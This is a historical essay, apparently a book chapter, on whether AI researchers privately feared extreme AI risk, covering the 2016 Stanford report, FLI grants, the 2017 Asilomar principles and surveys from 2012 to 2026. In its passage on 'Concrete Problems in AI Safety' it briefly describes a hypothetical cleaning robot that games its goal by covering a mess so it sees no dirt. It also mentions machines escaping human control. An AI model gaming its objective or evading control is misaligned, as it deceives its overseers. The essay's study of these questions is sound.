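The letter had said little about extreme risk, but a year later some of its signatories helped write a report that addressed the subject. *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (2016) was the first major report of Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, the program for which Horvitz had written his memo on loss of control. A standing committee of seven chose the theme and recruited a panel of 17, chaired by Peter Stone of the University of Texas at Austin. The panel began work in the autumn of 2015 and published the report in September 2016.

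The panel "found no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind". It reported that nobody had developed machines with their own long-term goals and intentions, or was likely to in the near future. In the overview, the panelists went further, writing that a race of superhuman robots was not on the horizon "or probably even possible". They warned that if society approached AI mainly with fear and suspicion, the resulting mistakes could slow its development or drive it underground, which would hinder safety work.

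At least five of the 17 panelists were among the letter's early signatories: Etzioni, the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, the law professor Ryan Calo, and the computer scientists Kevin Leyton-Brown and David Parkes. Horvitz, Tom Mitchell and Alan Mackworth, three of the seven committee members, were also early signatories. Others may have signed later.

Russell and Dafoe could have accepted the panel's main conclusion, because they did not think superintelligence was imminent either. The report covered only the years up to 2030 and a typical North American city, and it left out military uses. A panelist who feared a catastrophe in 2060 could have honestly endorsed the conclusion, just as a worried member of the 2009 AAAI panel could have endorsed its report.

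The remark about superhuman robots is harder to explain if the panelists were privately worried. A panelist who expected superintelligence had good reason to ask the chair to remove "probably even possible". The phrase stayed in, which suggests that none of the five signatories objected strongly, or that those who did were overruled. The phrase could also refer only to the robots of films and novels, which the panelists had just dismissed as fiction. A group report is weak evidence of what each member believed, since panelists rarely get to approve every sentence.

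The panel's recommendations resemble the short-term part of the 2015 research agenda. The panel asked governments to acquire technical expertise in AI and to put more resources into research on its fairness, security, privacy and effects on society. Signatories who sincerely wanted beneficial AI could see this as the work they had signed up for without needing an opinion on extreme risk.

### The grants

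Elon Musk had already compared AI to nuclear weapons, so his $10 million donation revealed little about AI researchers. Their response to the money is more relevant. FLI published a call for proposals in January 2015 that covered economics, law and ethics as well as computer science, and about 300 groups applied. On 1 July FLI announced 37 winning teams, which shared about $7 million, some of it from the foundation Open Philanthropy.

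A research center led by Bostrom received the largest grant, of $1.5 million. The other teams received much less.

Average of the other 36 grants: ($7.0 million − $1.5 million) / 36 ≈ $150,000.

Spread over three years, this is $50,000 a year, roughly enough to support one doctoral student at an American university.

The funded projects covered as wide a range of subjects as the research agenda. Russell's team worked on getting machines to learn what people value. Heather Roff studied human control of autonomous weapons, and Moshe Vardi was funded for a project on AI and the future of work. Selman won a small grant to study what computational complexity theory implies about how far AI systems can scale. He expected complexity to hinder superintelligence, so his project suited people who doubted superintelligence as well as those who expected it.

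The number of winners who were new to the subject depends on how the subject is defined. For several, the grants funded an existing interest. Bostrom, Russell and the MIRI researchers Benja Fallenstein and Katja Grace had already worked on extreme risk. Selman and Tom Dietterich had sat on the AAAI panel. Weld won a grant to add ethical considerations to automated planning, 21 years after his paper with Etzioni.

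The best candidates for newcomers are researchers such as Percy Liang of Stanford and Vincent Conitzer, then at Duke University, neither of whom appears among the early signatories. Liang's project was about detecting when machine learning systems fail. He and his student Jacob Steinhardt, who had signed the letter early, developed a way to estimate how often a model makes mistakes on new data without checking its answers. Conitzer's project was about building moral judgment into AI. He stayed in the area and later moved to Carnegie Mellon University, where he directs a laboratory that studies cooperation among AI systems. Both careers show that a grant could start or strengthen work on making AI beneficial, but not that either man feared extinction, and two people are too few to represent the 37 teams.

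Skeptics can object that researchers respond to funding. A professor who has spent years on software verification can describe the same work as AI safety in a grant application without changing her research or her beliefs. About 300 applicants competed for a small sum, and some of them very likely did this.

Applying for a grant of $50,000 a year suggests that a researcher did not find the topic embarrassing, but it doesn't show that they were worried. The money was not much of a temptation, since companies were paying machine learning experts several times as much, and few academics would risk their reputation on a subject they found ridiculous in order to support one student. But that risk was already smaller than it had been in 2009, because Hawking, Hinton and the president of AAAI had signed the letter.

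Staying in the subject after a grant ended is better evidence of concern, because someone who only wanted the money would have moved on. But researchers who stayed could apply for new money. Open Philanthropy soon became a much larger funder of AI safety than FLI, and in 2016 it gave more than $5 million to a new center at Berkeley led by Russell. The evidence is stronger for researchers who gave something up to stay, such as a promotion or a better-paid job.

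Russell's team produced some of the best-known work from this period. In 2016 Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and two colleagues published a paper on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which a person and a robot share a goal but only the person knows what it is. The robot therefore has a reason to watch the person, and the person has a reason to teach it, for example by demonstrating a task more slowly than usual. The paper developed the idea that Russell had described to Quanta Magazine using the example of the coffee-drinking homeowner. It is good evidence of his commitment, which was not in doubt.

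Safety research that did not depend on FLI's money would show that some researchers cared about safety without that incentive. One candidate is "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", published in June 2016 by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah, Steinhardt, Paul Christiano, John Schulman and Dan Mané. Three of the six worked at Google and one at OpenAI, a research laboratory that Musk and others had founded in December 2015. The example is imperfect because Christiano, then a graduate student at Berkeley, had an FLI grant. He and Steinhardt had also signed the letter early, and Christiano had been thinking about advanced AI for years. The paper probably did not depend on the grant, since companies paid most of its contributors' salaries.

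Amodei and his colleagues described five problems using the example of a cleaning robot. The robot might knock over a vase because going around it takes longer, or cheat by covering a mess so that it no longer sees any dirt. Its owner might not have time to check everything it does. It might try something dangerous while learning, such as putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet. And it might behave badly in a building unlike the one it trained in. Weld and Etzioni had raised a concern similar to the vase example in 1994, when they imagined a construction robot that leaves an oil slick on the highway.

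The paper also noted that people could discuss accidents productively without extreme scenarios. Researchers who shared Etzioni's opinions could therefore work on these problems alongside people who feared the loss of human control, and their publications would look the same. To find out whether a researcher was worried, an outsider would have to ask her, preferably in a way that let her answer anonymously.

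## The Asilomar conference and its 23 principles, 2017

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) asked researchers about AI risk at its second conference, but it was looking for statements that nearly everyone could support, so the researchers' answers reveal little about their private fears. Beneficial AI 2017 ran from 5 to 8 January 2017 at Asilomar, where the AAAI panel had met eight years earlier. According to FLI's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017), the organizers wanted to identify the AI community's shared vision for the technology, "should it exist".

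*Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017) listed more than 150 participants, about twice as many as in San Juan. LeCun, Bengio, Ng, Etzioni and Rus had all missed the first meeting but spoke at the second. LeCun, Ng and Etzioni had publicly played down the danger of superintelligence, so the second meeting was a better test of whether skeptics would support a statement about extreme risk.

The participants were still not typical of the field. Many worked for organizations concerned with extreme risk, and about one in six had won a grant from the host, FLI. These 25 grant winners had just given talks at a two-day workshop before the conference. The conference's sponsors included Elon Musk, Jaan Tallinn and Open Philanthropy.

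### How FLI chose the principles

The organizers read existing reports on the opportunities and threats of AI and compiled a long list of opinions on how to manage it. They looked for overlap, condensed the list into draft principles, and surveyed the participants before the meeting for changes and additions. They took a heavily revised list to Asilomar.

At Asilomar, small groups discussed the drafts, suggested several new principles, and sometimes wrote competing versions of the same principle. FLI then surveyed all participants on every version. Each of the final 23 principles had the support of at least 90% of participants. New Atlas' *Move over Asimov* gave the same threshold but described the voters as scientists, although they also included lawyers, investors and the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt.

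FLI's account of the process omits the vote on each principle, the number of people who answered, and whether they answered anonymously. It also omits the versions that failed, which would be more informative than those that passed because they would show where disagreement began.

If everyone voted, 16 people could block a principle. To see how this affects the wording, suppose 40 of 155 participants believed AI would probably cause a catastrophe, 90 thought only that the possibility deserved much more research, and 25 considered the subject a distraction.

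AI will probably cause a catastrophe: 40/155 ≈ 26%, rejected.

People should do much more research on AI catastrophes: 130/155 ≈ 84%, rejected.

People should prepare for risks in proportion to their size: 155/155 = 100%, accepted.

If 40 people in the middle group secretly shared the stronger fear and decided to admit it, support for the first statement would double to 52%, but FLI would still publish the same text. Under a 90% rule, the wording depends on what the least worried participants will accept and hardly at all on how worried everyone else is. The rule also let worried participants block statements they disliked, such as a claim that superintelligence is impossible.

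### What a skeptic could accept

The 2015 letter did not mention superintelligence or extinction. Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) groups the last five of its 23 principles as "Longer-term Issues", and these mention superintelligence and "existential risks", meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future. Signing the principles therefore required slightly more tolerance for the subject than signing the letter, but a skeptic could accept each one.

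The Capability Caution principle recommends avoiding strong assumptions about upper limits on future AI, since there is no consensus about them. A researcher who thinks machines are unlikely ever to surpass people can agree with it, but one who is certain they never will cannot. Some participants agreed for optimistic reasons. Guruduth Banavar of IBM told Conn (2017), in *How Smart Can AI Get?*, that he didn't want artificial limits on how advanced AI could become. His colleague Francesca Rossi saw no upper limit to how much AI could help people make better decisions. By contrast, Roman Yampolskiy supported the principle because he thought safety researchers should plan for the worst case, as cryptographers do.

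The Importance principle asks people to prepare carefully for advanced AI, because it might bring "a profound change in the history of life on Earth". Toby Walsh agreed, but told Conn (2017), in *Toby Walsh Interview*, that the same was true of the steam engine and perhaps of fire. Someone who expects AI to cure diseases and put truck drivers out of work could endorse this principle without seeing any threat to humanity.

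The Risks principle comes closest to a statement of concern. It calls for planning for and mitigating AI risks, especially catastrophic or existential ones, with efforts "commensurate with their expected impact". Expected impact is usually the probability of an outcome multiplied by how bad it would be, so the effort the principle requires depends on a probability that it doesn't give. Counting only the roughly 7.5 billion people alive in 2017, the expected number of deaths from extinction would be about 750 million for a participant who thought the chance was 10%, and about 75 for one who thought it was 0.000001%.

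Expected deaths at 10%: 0.1 × 7.5 billion = 750 million.

Expected deaths at 0.000001%: 0.00000001 × 7.5 billion = 75.

These two people could sign the same sentence while disagreeing ten-million-fold about what it required. The second figure was an example from Patrick Lin, a philosopher who attended. He told Conn (2017), in *Patrick Lin Interview*, that such calculations can mislead when the harm is enormous and the probability is tiny. Even 0.000001% can seem to justify vast spending if the calculation counts all the future generations who would never be born. He wanted FLI to explain what "commensurate" meant.

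In Conn's *Can We Properly Prepare for the Risks of Superintelligent AI?* (2017), Nate Soares, who ran MIRI, objected that the principle was too vague. He thought the attention a risk receives should depend on how much good it would do, because people may be able to make progress on a smaller risk and none on a larger one. He also noted that the principle doesn't include the claim that the usual methods of building very capable AI are dangerous. In his own version, he wrote that mishandling machines with human-level ability to learn and plan "poses enormous global accident risks", and that researchers should work together closely enough that nobody feels pressured to cut corners.

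Soares's version would have been a better test of concern, since Etzioni or LeCun would have had good reason to reject it. Bart Selman, who thought the published principle was very reasonable, said he was "quite certain" the risk was not zero. But he said only a subcommunity of researchers needed to take such issues seriously, and in 2015 he had similarly recommended that a few people do so.

The principle on recursive self-improvement calls for strict safety and control measures for AI systems designed to improve or copy themselves in ways that could rapidly increase their quality or number. Someone who thinks nobody will ever build such a system could still agree to it. The principle also makes sense without an intelligence explosion, because computer worms already copy themselves and do damage. The participants had not settled whether an explosion was likely, since a panel at the workshop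 debated whether self-improvement would lead to a fast takeoff, a slow one or none at all.

Under the Common Good principle, people should develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity and in the service of widely shared ethical ideals. It is also conditional, and it concerns who benefits from superintelligence rather than whether anyone could control it. A researcher could support it out of fear that one government or company would use a perfectly obedient machine to dominate everyone else. Lin called it perhaps the most ambitious principle, because people would first have to agree on which ideals they shared.

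### The signatures

More than 1,500 people had signed the principles by 31 January, according to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *CSER at the Asilomar Beneficial AI 2017 Conference* (2017). FLI's counter now shows 5,720 signatures, 1,797 from AI and robotics researchers and 3,923 from others. The text on the same page still gives 1,200 researchers and 2,342 others, and an early report by Gizmodo Australia gave 880 researchers among nearly 2,300 signatories. Researchers' share of the signatories fell from about 38% in the Gizmodo report to 34% in the page's text and 31% on the counter.

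The list drew about half as many signatures as the 2015 letter. Some researchers may have disliked its reference to existential risks, but it was also longer, which gave readers more to dispute, and it was FLI's third open letter on AI in two years. Signatories endorsed the list as a whole, so a researcher who cared only about privacy, the subject of two principles, signed the same list as one who feared extinction.

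The list was also easy for politicians to support. AGORA's *California ACR 96 Asilomar AI Principles 2023*, an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, records a California resolution in support of all 23 principles. The resolution is little evidence that the state's legislators were worried about recursive self-improvement, which one of the principles covers.

The participants' agreement is better evidence than the thousands of signatures collected online, because the participants had debated the wording. But FLI chose the final wording because participants liked it. Their later signatures mostly repeat the result of the vote, so counting both would count the same opinion twice.

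### What Scott Alexander saw

Scott Alexander attended the conference, and his report on Slate Star Codex contains some of the best evidence for hidden interest in AI safety. It also contains a good reason to doubt that the participants agreed. He thought the event served partly to make AI safety research respectable. In an especially popular talk on "breaking the taboo", the speaker described a postdoctoral researcher and a professor who had each hidden their safety work from the other.

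If the story is true, it is a good example of pluralistic ignorance. Each man misjudged a colleague he probably saw every week and hid his work from the person who could most easily have told him he was not alone. It also suggests that secrecy was a problem even for an established professor, and that skeptics are wrong to assume silent researchers had nothing to hide.

However, the story is second-hand and anonymous. The conference discouraged participants from reporting who said what, so Alexander named neither the speaker nor the two researchers, and he gave no date. Nobody can check whether the speaker knew the researchers or was repeating a story that had been exaggerated. A speaker urging people to break a taboo would also choose the most striking example. The two men hid an interest in AI safety, which doesn't require a fear of extinction.

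Even if the story is true, it is weak evidence of how common such cases were. Suppose one postdoc in 20 and one professor in 20 secretly worked on safety, and they were paired at random.

Pairs in which both were hiding it: 1/20 × 1/20 = 1/400.

Among 4,000 such pairs, about ten would fit the story even if 95% of researchers had no secret interest. Postdocs tend to choose professors with similar interests, which would produce more matches. The story therefore shows that researchers could hide their interest, but the minority who did so could have been small or large.

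Alexander thought the program made it easier to attend because it put an afternoon on superintelligence in the middle of several days of talks on weapons, biased algorithms and jobs. Researchers could tell their friends that they had come for the other subjects and happened to be nearby when Musk spoke. The schedule broadly fits this description, since one of the five main sessions was on superintelligence. The excuse would have been useful to researchers who were merely curious as well as to those who were secretly worried.

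Prestigious researchers, many of them publicly skeptical of superintelligence, then heard other prestigious people call for an end to the taboo and saw them applauded. After that, people talked about their lucrative grants. Alexander concluded that the meeting had done a great job of creating common knowledge that everyone thought research on aligning AI with human goals was valuable, in a way "not entirely constrained by whether any such agreement actually existed". People can't know something that is false, so if the agreement did not exist, the meeting created a shared false belief.

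He did not claim that the agreement was false, and people had agreed only that the research was valuable, which LeCun and Etzioni could accept. But he described how a worried minority could seem to speak for a whole room. A skeptic who heard the applause could not tell how many other skeptics were clapping out of politeness, and would have misjudged the room just as the postdoc misjudged his professor.

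Some of the agreement probably rested on the quality of the research, which a researcher could find interesting without being afraid of AI. Alexander described an idea for machines that treat a reward as information about what people want, rather than as the thing to maximize. A machine that is uncertain what people want has reason to let someone switch it off, since that person may know better. The technical participants he heard thought this was possible but would require rebuilding reinforcement learning from the ground up.

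Alexander was less impressed by the principles, most of which he called "generic platitudes". He compared the brilliant people debating them over lunch to people in a sensory deprivation tank, whose brains invent things to perceive because they get so little input. His own table had a calm discussion led by a Harvard philosophy professor. Friends at other tables reported reactions from eye-rolling to strong emotion, and his girlfriend told him people at some tables had nearly come to blows.

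Participants who came close to blows over the wording probably did not think they were debating platitudes. They may have cared about a subject other than superintelligence, such as weapons or unemployment, or the drafts may have been more controversial than the final text. Either way, shallow endorsement is a poor explanation for the signatures of people who argued about the wording. It is a better explanation for someone who signed after finding the finished list online and recognizing the names on it.

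### The superintelligence panel

The most widely seen part of the conference was a filmed panel on Saturday afternoon, where Max Tegmark asked nine people what would probably happen if researchers built human-level AI. The panelists were Musk, Stuart Russell, Selman, Nick Bostrom, Tallinn, DeepMind's Demis Hassabis, the futurist Ray Kurzweil, the writer Sam Harris and the philosopher David Chalmers. Press coverage made the panel seem more central than it was. Big Think, for example, used the title of that afternoon's session, "Superintelligence: Science or Fiction?", as the name of the whole conference.

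The panel is poor evidence of what AI researchers in general believed. Kurzweil and Musk were famous for their predictions about AI, and Bostrom, Tallinn and Russell had been warning about it for years. Selman was the only one of the nine with a record of doubting superintelligence. The famous video of the panel does not include LeCun, Etzioni and Bengio, who had appeared that morning on a panel about how to build human-level AI, or Ng and Rus, who had discussed automation the day before.

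As Lin remembered it, two of the panelists talked about people misusing AI rather than losing control of it. Kurzweil argued that even perfect AI would leave the social and political problem of preventing people from abusing its power. Harris made a similar point by imagining that God had handed humanity a perfect AI. Lin thought the Safety principle left a gap here, because he read it as mainly about technology.

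People were unlikely to admit hidden fears in a recording like this one. FLI published talks and videos only with the speakers' approval, and those on stage and on camera with Musk knew that their colleagues might watch.

### What participants told FLI

FLI also published interviews with 15 people, most of whom had attended the conference, and listed them in its *Discussion About the Asilomar AI Principles*. The interviews are more useful than the signatures because people explained what they had agreed to, in several cases within weeks of the meeting. FLI had an interest in showing support for its principles, and the interviewees knew they were speaking to the conference's host, so their reservations deserve particular weight.

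Bengio is the most important example. In *Yoshua Bengio Interview* (Conn, 2017), published within two weeks of the meeting, Conn suggested to him that he hadn't been thinking about AI safety as much before the conference. "True," he answered. He said that he had not really known the community before, that the discussions of safe AI had left a strong impression on him, and that he found Russell's proposals inspiring. Conn's question was leading, but Bengio could easily have replied that he had been worried for years.

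Bengio had signed the 2015 letter, but his signature was not evidence of latent concern, which came two years later if at all. His account is consistent with a growing interest in the subject, partly prompted by the meeting, but does not yet show a fear of extinction. He was especially concerned about the misuse of AI, which he thought the conference had neglected, and about its use in weapons. He signed the principles despite disagreeing with some of the wording because he thought it important to send a message. He would have changed the Value Alignment principle, under which designers should be able to assure that highly autonomous systems share human values, because he doubted that anyone could guarantee this.

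Daniel Weld, who with Etzioni had called for safer software agents in 1994, said in the Future of Life Institute's *Dan Weld Interview* that he had been "a little bit torn" about signing. He agreed with the Risks principle but was uneasy about its implicit premise that AI had a significant probability of threatening humanity's existence. He had the same reaction to Capability Caution, which seemed to him to imply that superhuman AI was coming very soon.

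Weld didn't want people to spend much time on extinction because he thought it distracted them from unemployment and terrorism. His example of a dangerous system was an automated trading program at Knight Capital, which lost $440 million in 45 minutes. He noted that the program was much less intelligent than AlphaGo, which couldn't hurt anyone, and concluded that the immediate danger depended more on what a system had the power to do than on its intelligence. He still applauded research on more general AI. His is probably the best-documented case of narrow agreement among the signatories, and it shows that someone who thought the subject of "existential risks" was overrated could still sign a text containing the phrase.

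Others had modest reasons to sign. Stefano Ermon, a Stanford computer scientist, told Conn (2017), in *Stefano Ermon Interview*, that the list seemed balanced, that he had not wanted anything too extreme, and that his signature might draw slightly more attention to the issues. Walsh found it "hard to disagree" with many of the principles, though he thought there were too many and that several applied to all of science. He wanted to delete "highly" from the Value Alignment principle because existing systems already had bad values. His examples were Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that posted racist messages, and software that he said discriminated against Black defendants in sentencing.

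Lin supported the list because it combined proposals from several other groups. None of these five (Bengio, Weld, Ermon, Walsh and Lin) gave a fear of human extinction as a reason for signing. This is a small sample, and some had more opportunity than others to mention it. Bengio's interview covered none of the long-term principles, while the other four each discussed at least one. The interviewer asked Weld directly whether narrow but superhuman AI could threaten humanity's existence, and he replied that he was less concerned about existential risks than about catastrophic ones.

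Selman, who had also been at the San Juan meeting, told Conn (2017) in *Bart Selman Interview* that his highlight was how much progress researchers had made on safety since that meeting. Progress in the research needn't mean that he or anyone else had become more afraid.

### Critics of the list

FLI did not treat the list as final. Future of Life Institute's *FLI January, 2017 Newsletter* (2017) described the principles as material for vigorous discussion and as "aspirational goals". Conn followed with a weekly series of articles that published participants' objections and asked readers for their own. But FLI has not adopted Walsh's correction, for example, and the Value Alignment principle still applies only to "highly" autonomous systems.

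The philosopher Susan Schneider told Conn (2017), in *Susan Schneider Interview*, that the Research Culture principle, which calls for cooperation, trust and transparency, was a nice ideal but that some organizations and governments might not follow it. Lin likewise warned that principles alone would not stop many people from doing bad things. A signatory who expected nobody to enforce the list had even less reason to worry about how it might affect her.

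Some of Alexander's readers compared the meeting with the 1975 conference of biologists at Asilomar. One complained that the biologists had banned techniques that later became routine, delaying research for little benefit, and was pleased that the AI meeting had been more of an exchange of ideas. Another thought the biologists' caution had been sensible given how little they knew about genes. The biologists had accepted limits on their own experiments, while none of the 23 principles clearly required AI researchers to stop anything they were doing. The AI researchers' agreement is therefore weaker evidence of concern than the biologists' was.

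A more fundamental criticism is about where the ideas came from. Garbowski (2018), in *A critical analysis of the Asilomar AI principles*, lists science fiction, including films and computer games, among the main sources of inspiration for AI ethics. This may help explain why the subject embarrassed some researchers, though ideas from fiction can still be correct.

Bill Hibbard, who had criticized the AAAI panel for reassuring the public, publicly refused to sign the principles. He argued in *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means* (2017) that the public should know what every advanced AI system is for and how it works. The principles call for explanations only when AI causes harm or takes part in a judicial decision. He feared that the owners of powerful systems would become enormously rich, enhance their own brains, and use talking machines to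 manipulate everyone else's opinions. Without transparency, people would have to trust the owners to interpret vague principles fairly.

He also answered the objection that openness would help criminals build dangerous AI. Volkswagen had hidden its cheating on emissions tests in secret software, so respectable companies needed scrutiny too. Governments could look for secret AI projects by their heavy use of processors and electricity, and by their need to collect data from the world.

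Hibbard had attended the San Juan meeting and signed the 2015 letter, but FLI did not invite him to Asilomar, where he believed he could have argued for a stronger principle. He was one of the few AI researchers who had worried publicly about superintelligence for years. He agreed with the principles on capability caution and importance, but he did not sign the 2017 list because he thought it asked for too little.

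## Anonymous surveys of researchers, 2012 to 2026

Hibbard criticized the principles under his own name, which a researcher who feared ridicule might not have done. Such a researcher could admit a worry on an anonymous questionnaire without risking her reputation, so anonymous surveys are the best available check on unspoken concern. The fear of speaking up apparently lasted long after the letter, since in 2023 the non-profit Center for AI Safety wrote in its *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* that it could be difficult to voice concerns about the most severe dangers.

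However, a questionnaire can also prompt people to form a new opinion. A researcher who answers "5%" to a question about human extinction may have privately believed it for years, or may have first thought of the number when asked.

### Polls before the letter

In 1972, long before FLI existed, the British AI pioneer Donald Michie polled 67 British and American computer scientists working in or close to machine intelligence. According to *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), about half of those who answered a question about the risk of an ultimate "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines considered it negligible. Most of the others called it substantial, and a few called it overwhelming. Michie published the results in *Nature* in 1973 but did not report how many people answered that question. A respondent could also have called the risk substantial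 while expecting a takeover only in 200 years.

By 2006 few researchers thought human-level machines were near. At a Dartmouth College conference marking the field's 50th anniversary, 123 participants voted on the earliest date by which machines could simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Fifty chose "more than 50 years" and 50 chose "never". Most participants therefore had good reason not to worry, and they probably weren't hiding any fear.

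Müller and Bostrom ran the most useful survey from the years just before the letter. Between November 2012 and the middle of 2013 they contacted about 550 people in four groups. They asked them to assume that machines would one day match or surpass an ordinary person in most jobs, and then to give the probability of each of five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". The table gives each group's average probability for the two worst outcomes.

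| Group | Replies | On balance bad | Existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 (49%) | 17% | 18% |
| Participants in two 2012 conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 (65%) | 12% | 24% |
| Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of about 250 (10%) | 13% | 6% |
| The 100 most cited AI authors | 29 of 100 (29%) | 13% | 8% |
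| Everyone | 170 of 549 (31%) | 13% | 18% |

Müller and Bostrom concluded that experts saw a 31% chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome. But 115 of the 170 answers came from people who had attended conferences that one or both of them had organized. The Greek researchers and the most cited authors, who mostly did technical work, together gave existential catastrophe an average probability of 7%. Walsh (2017) objected in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* that only 29 of the respondents were leading experts. He expected researchers in artificial general intelligence (AI with abilities as broad as a person's) to be predisposed to think it would come soon.

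The 29 respondents from the 100 most cited AI researchers are the most relevant group, because they resemble the eminent, silent scientists in the latent concern story. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell pointed out in MIT Technology Review that more than half of the 29 saw at least a 15% chance that the effect of human-level AI would be bad or extremely bad. So even if none of the 71 people who didn't reply saw any danger, at least 15 of the 100 privately saw a considerable chance of a bad outcome well over a year before the letter.

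This is probably the best survey evidence for latent concern, but a bad outcome could mean mass unemployment or a world run by a few rich companies, and the same group gave good outcomes a 60% chance on average. Some of the 15 may also have said the same thing in public.

Müller and Bostrom's survey was not fully anonymous either, because they sent each person in three of the groups a unique link and could see who had replied. Researchers worried about AI had little reason to hide it from them, since the invitation mentioned Bostrom's forthcoming book on superintelligence, but skeptics might have ignored the invitation for the same reason. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher famous for criticizing AI, refused to answer "such a biased questionnaire" and called it a waste of time. Müller and Bostrom then pressed 28 randomly chosen people who hadn't replied, and three answered. All three expected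 human-level AI earlier than their group's average, which is no sign that skeptics had stayed away. But three answers are too few to settle this, and Müller and Bostrom compared them only on timing.

### Etzioni's single question

Oren Etzioni, who had signed the letter but thought fears of AI were overblown, doubted that Bostrom's respondents represented the field. In March 2016, AAAI sent an anonymous survey on his behalf to 193 of its Fellows, whom it honors for sustained contributions to AI. The survey consisted of Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and one question, "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?"

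In 2016, Oren Etzioni asked Fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence when they thought superintelligence would be achieved. According to *Etzioni 2016 survey*, by Katja Grace's research project AI Impacts, 80 Fellows replied, or 41%. None chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years, and 25% chose never. Walsh lists Geoffrey Hinton and Peter Norvig, who both signed the open letter, among the respondents.

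Etzioni presented these answers as evidence that few experts considered AI a threat to humanity. Dafoe and Russell objected that Etzioni's survey, unlike Bostrom's, had not asked about a threat to humanity. They also saw no conflict between the two surveys, since more than half of Bostrom's respondents had likewise thought it would take more than 25 years to reach even a 50% chance of human-level AI, and Bostrom himself thought their estimates were too early. They added that Etzioni's headline could as easily have been that 75% of experts think superintelligent AI is inevitable.

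Etzioni replied that both sides agreed scientists should assess claims about risk with data, and that his article had offered "unique data on this topic". He did not explain how respondents' predicted dates could indicate whether they felt threatened.

Dafoe and Russell were right about this, but the answers are still somewhat useful. The 20 Fellows who chose "never" cannot have been hiding a fear of superintelligence, although they could have feared less capable machines. The usual account, that researchers had unspoken concerns, therefore does not fit about a quarter of the eminent researchers who replied. The 54 who chose "more than 25 years" could have held almost any opinion about the danger, since Russell, who was worried about it, was one of them.

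### Russell's argument on a questionnaire

A few weeks later, AI Impacts and its collaborators asked machine learning researchers directly about Russell's argument, in a survey reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017). They contacted 1,634 people who had published at two leading conferences in 2015, and 352 of them (21%) responded between 3 May and 28 June 2016. The survey was confidential and took about 12 minutes. The invitation did not reveal the survey's subject, and respondents received a random selection of the questions.

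Some respondents read an excerpt from Russell's argument about the danger of capable machines with badly chosen goals, then judged whether it pointed at an important problem and how valuable it was to work on that problem today. In a separate question, they said how much society should prioritize AI safety research. Each question had five possible answers, which the table orders from least to most concerned.

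| Question | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the argument point at an important problem? | 11% | 19% | 31% | 34% | 5% |
| How valuable is work on it today, compared with other problems in AI? | 22% | 41% | 28% | 7% | 1.4% |
| How much should society prioritize AI safety research, compared with now? | 5% | 6% | 41% | 35% | 12% |

For the first question, 1 means "not a real problem", 3 means a moderately important one and 5 means "among the most important problems in the field". For the others, 1 means "much less" and 5 means "much more".

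Grace wrote in AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) that it is hard to tell from people's public statements whether they are a loud minority or "the vocal tip of an opinion iceberg". She thought the survey confirmed widespread support for concern about AI risk, and the first row of the table seems to agree with her view. Seventy percent of respondents thought Russell had identified at least a moderately important problem, many more than had ever written about it.

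The second row shows that support was mild. Sixty-three percent thought working on the problem was less valuable than working on other problems in AI, and only about 8% thought it was more valuable. Few of the 63% are likely to have been frightened, though someone who feared that machines would escape human control might still have preferred to wait until researchers knew what such machines would look like. Most of them probably thought the argument was sound but the problem was distant, which is close to narrow agreement.

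The third row is also weaker evidence than it looks. Grace and colleagues defined safety research to include work on existential risks, methods for making algorithms easier to understand, and policy research on how the public could benefit from AI. A researcher who wanted to know why her image classifier made mistakes had reason to choose "more". The definition was nearly as broad as the open letter's, and research defined this way attracted similar support.

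Grace and colleagues also repeated Müller and Bostrom's question about the long-run impact of human-level AI, but defined human-level AI as machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median respondent gave a 5% chance to an outcome that was "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

Respondents may not have felt alarmed when they gave the 5% figure. A third of them said they had thought only a little or very little about when human-level AI would arrive, while 39% had thought about it a lot or a great deal. The wording of questions also affected their estimates. Respondents asked directly for the probability of human-level AI within 20 years gave 10%, but those who had first considered several specific jobs gave 0.01%. Grace suspected that the 5% might turn out to be a misuse of small probabilities, in which case these researchers had no settled view to hide.

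Some respondents were skeptical even in private. Half thought that even if AI systems did nearly all research, technological progress was unlikely to become more than ten times faster within five years. In another question, 74 people described the misunderstandings that they thought lay behind fears of AI, and 11 of them mentioned the belief that AI will control people or come into conflict with them. Much of the public skepticism in 2016 therefore seems to have been sincere.

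### From 2019 to 2026

*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that AI and machine learning researchers surveyed in late 2019 were still significantly optimistic about the effect of human-level AI on society.

AI Impacts repeated its survey in 2022 with 738 researchers and in October 2023 with 2,778. Almost all the questions stayed the same, according to its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). In 2022, the median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome was 5% (*Generative AI in Cybersecurity*, 2024), the same as in 2016.

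In 2023 participants also answered one of three more explicit questions, according to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). The first asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The second attributed the disaster to people's inability to control advanced AI, and the third limited it to the next 100 years. The median answer to the first question, among 1,321 respondents, was again 5%, but the mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). A mean so far above the median implies that a minority were very worried. Depending on the question, 38% to 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

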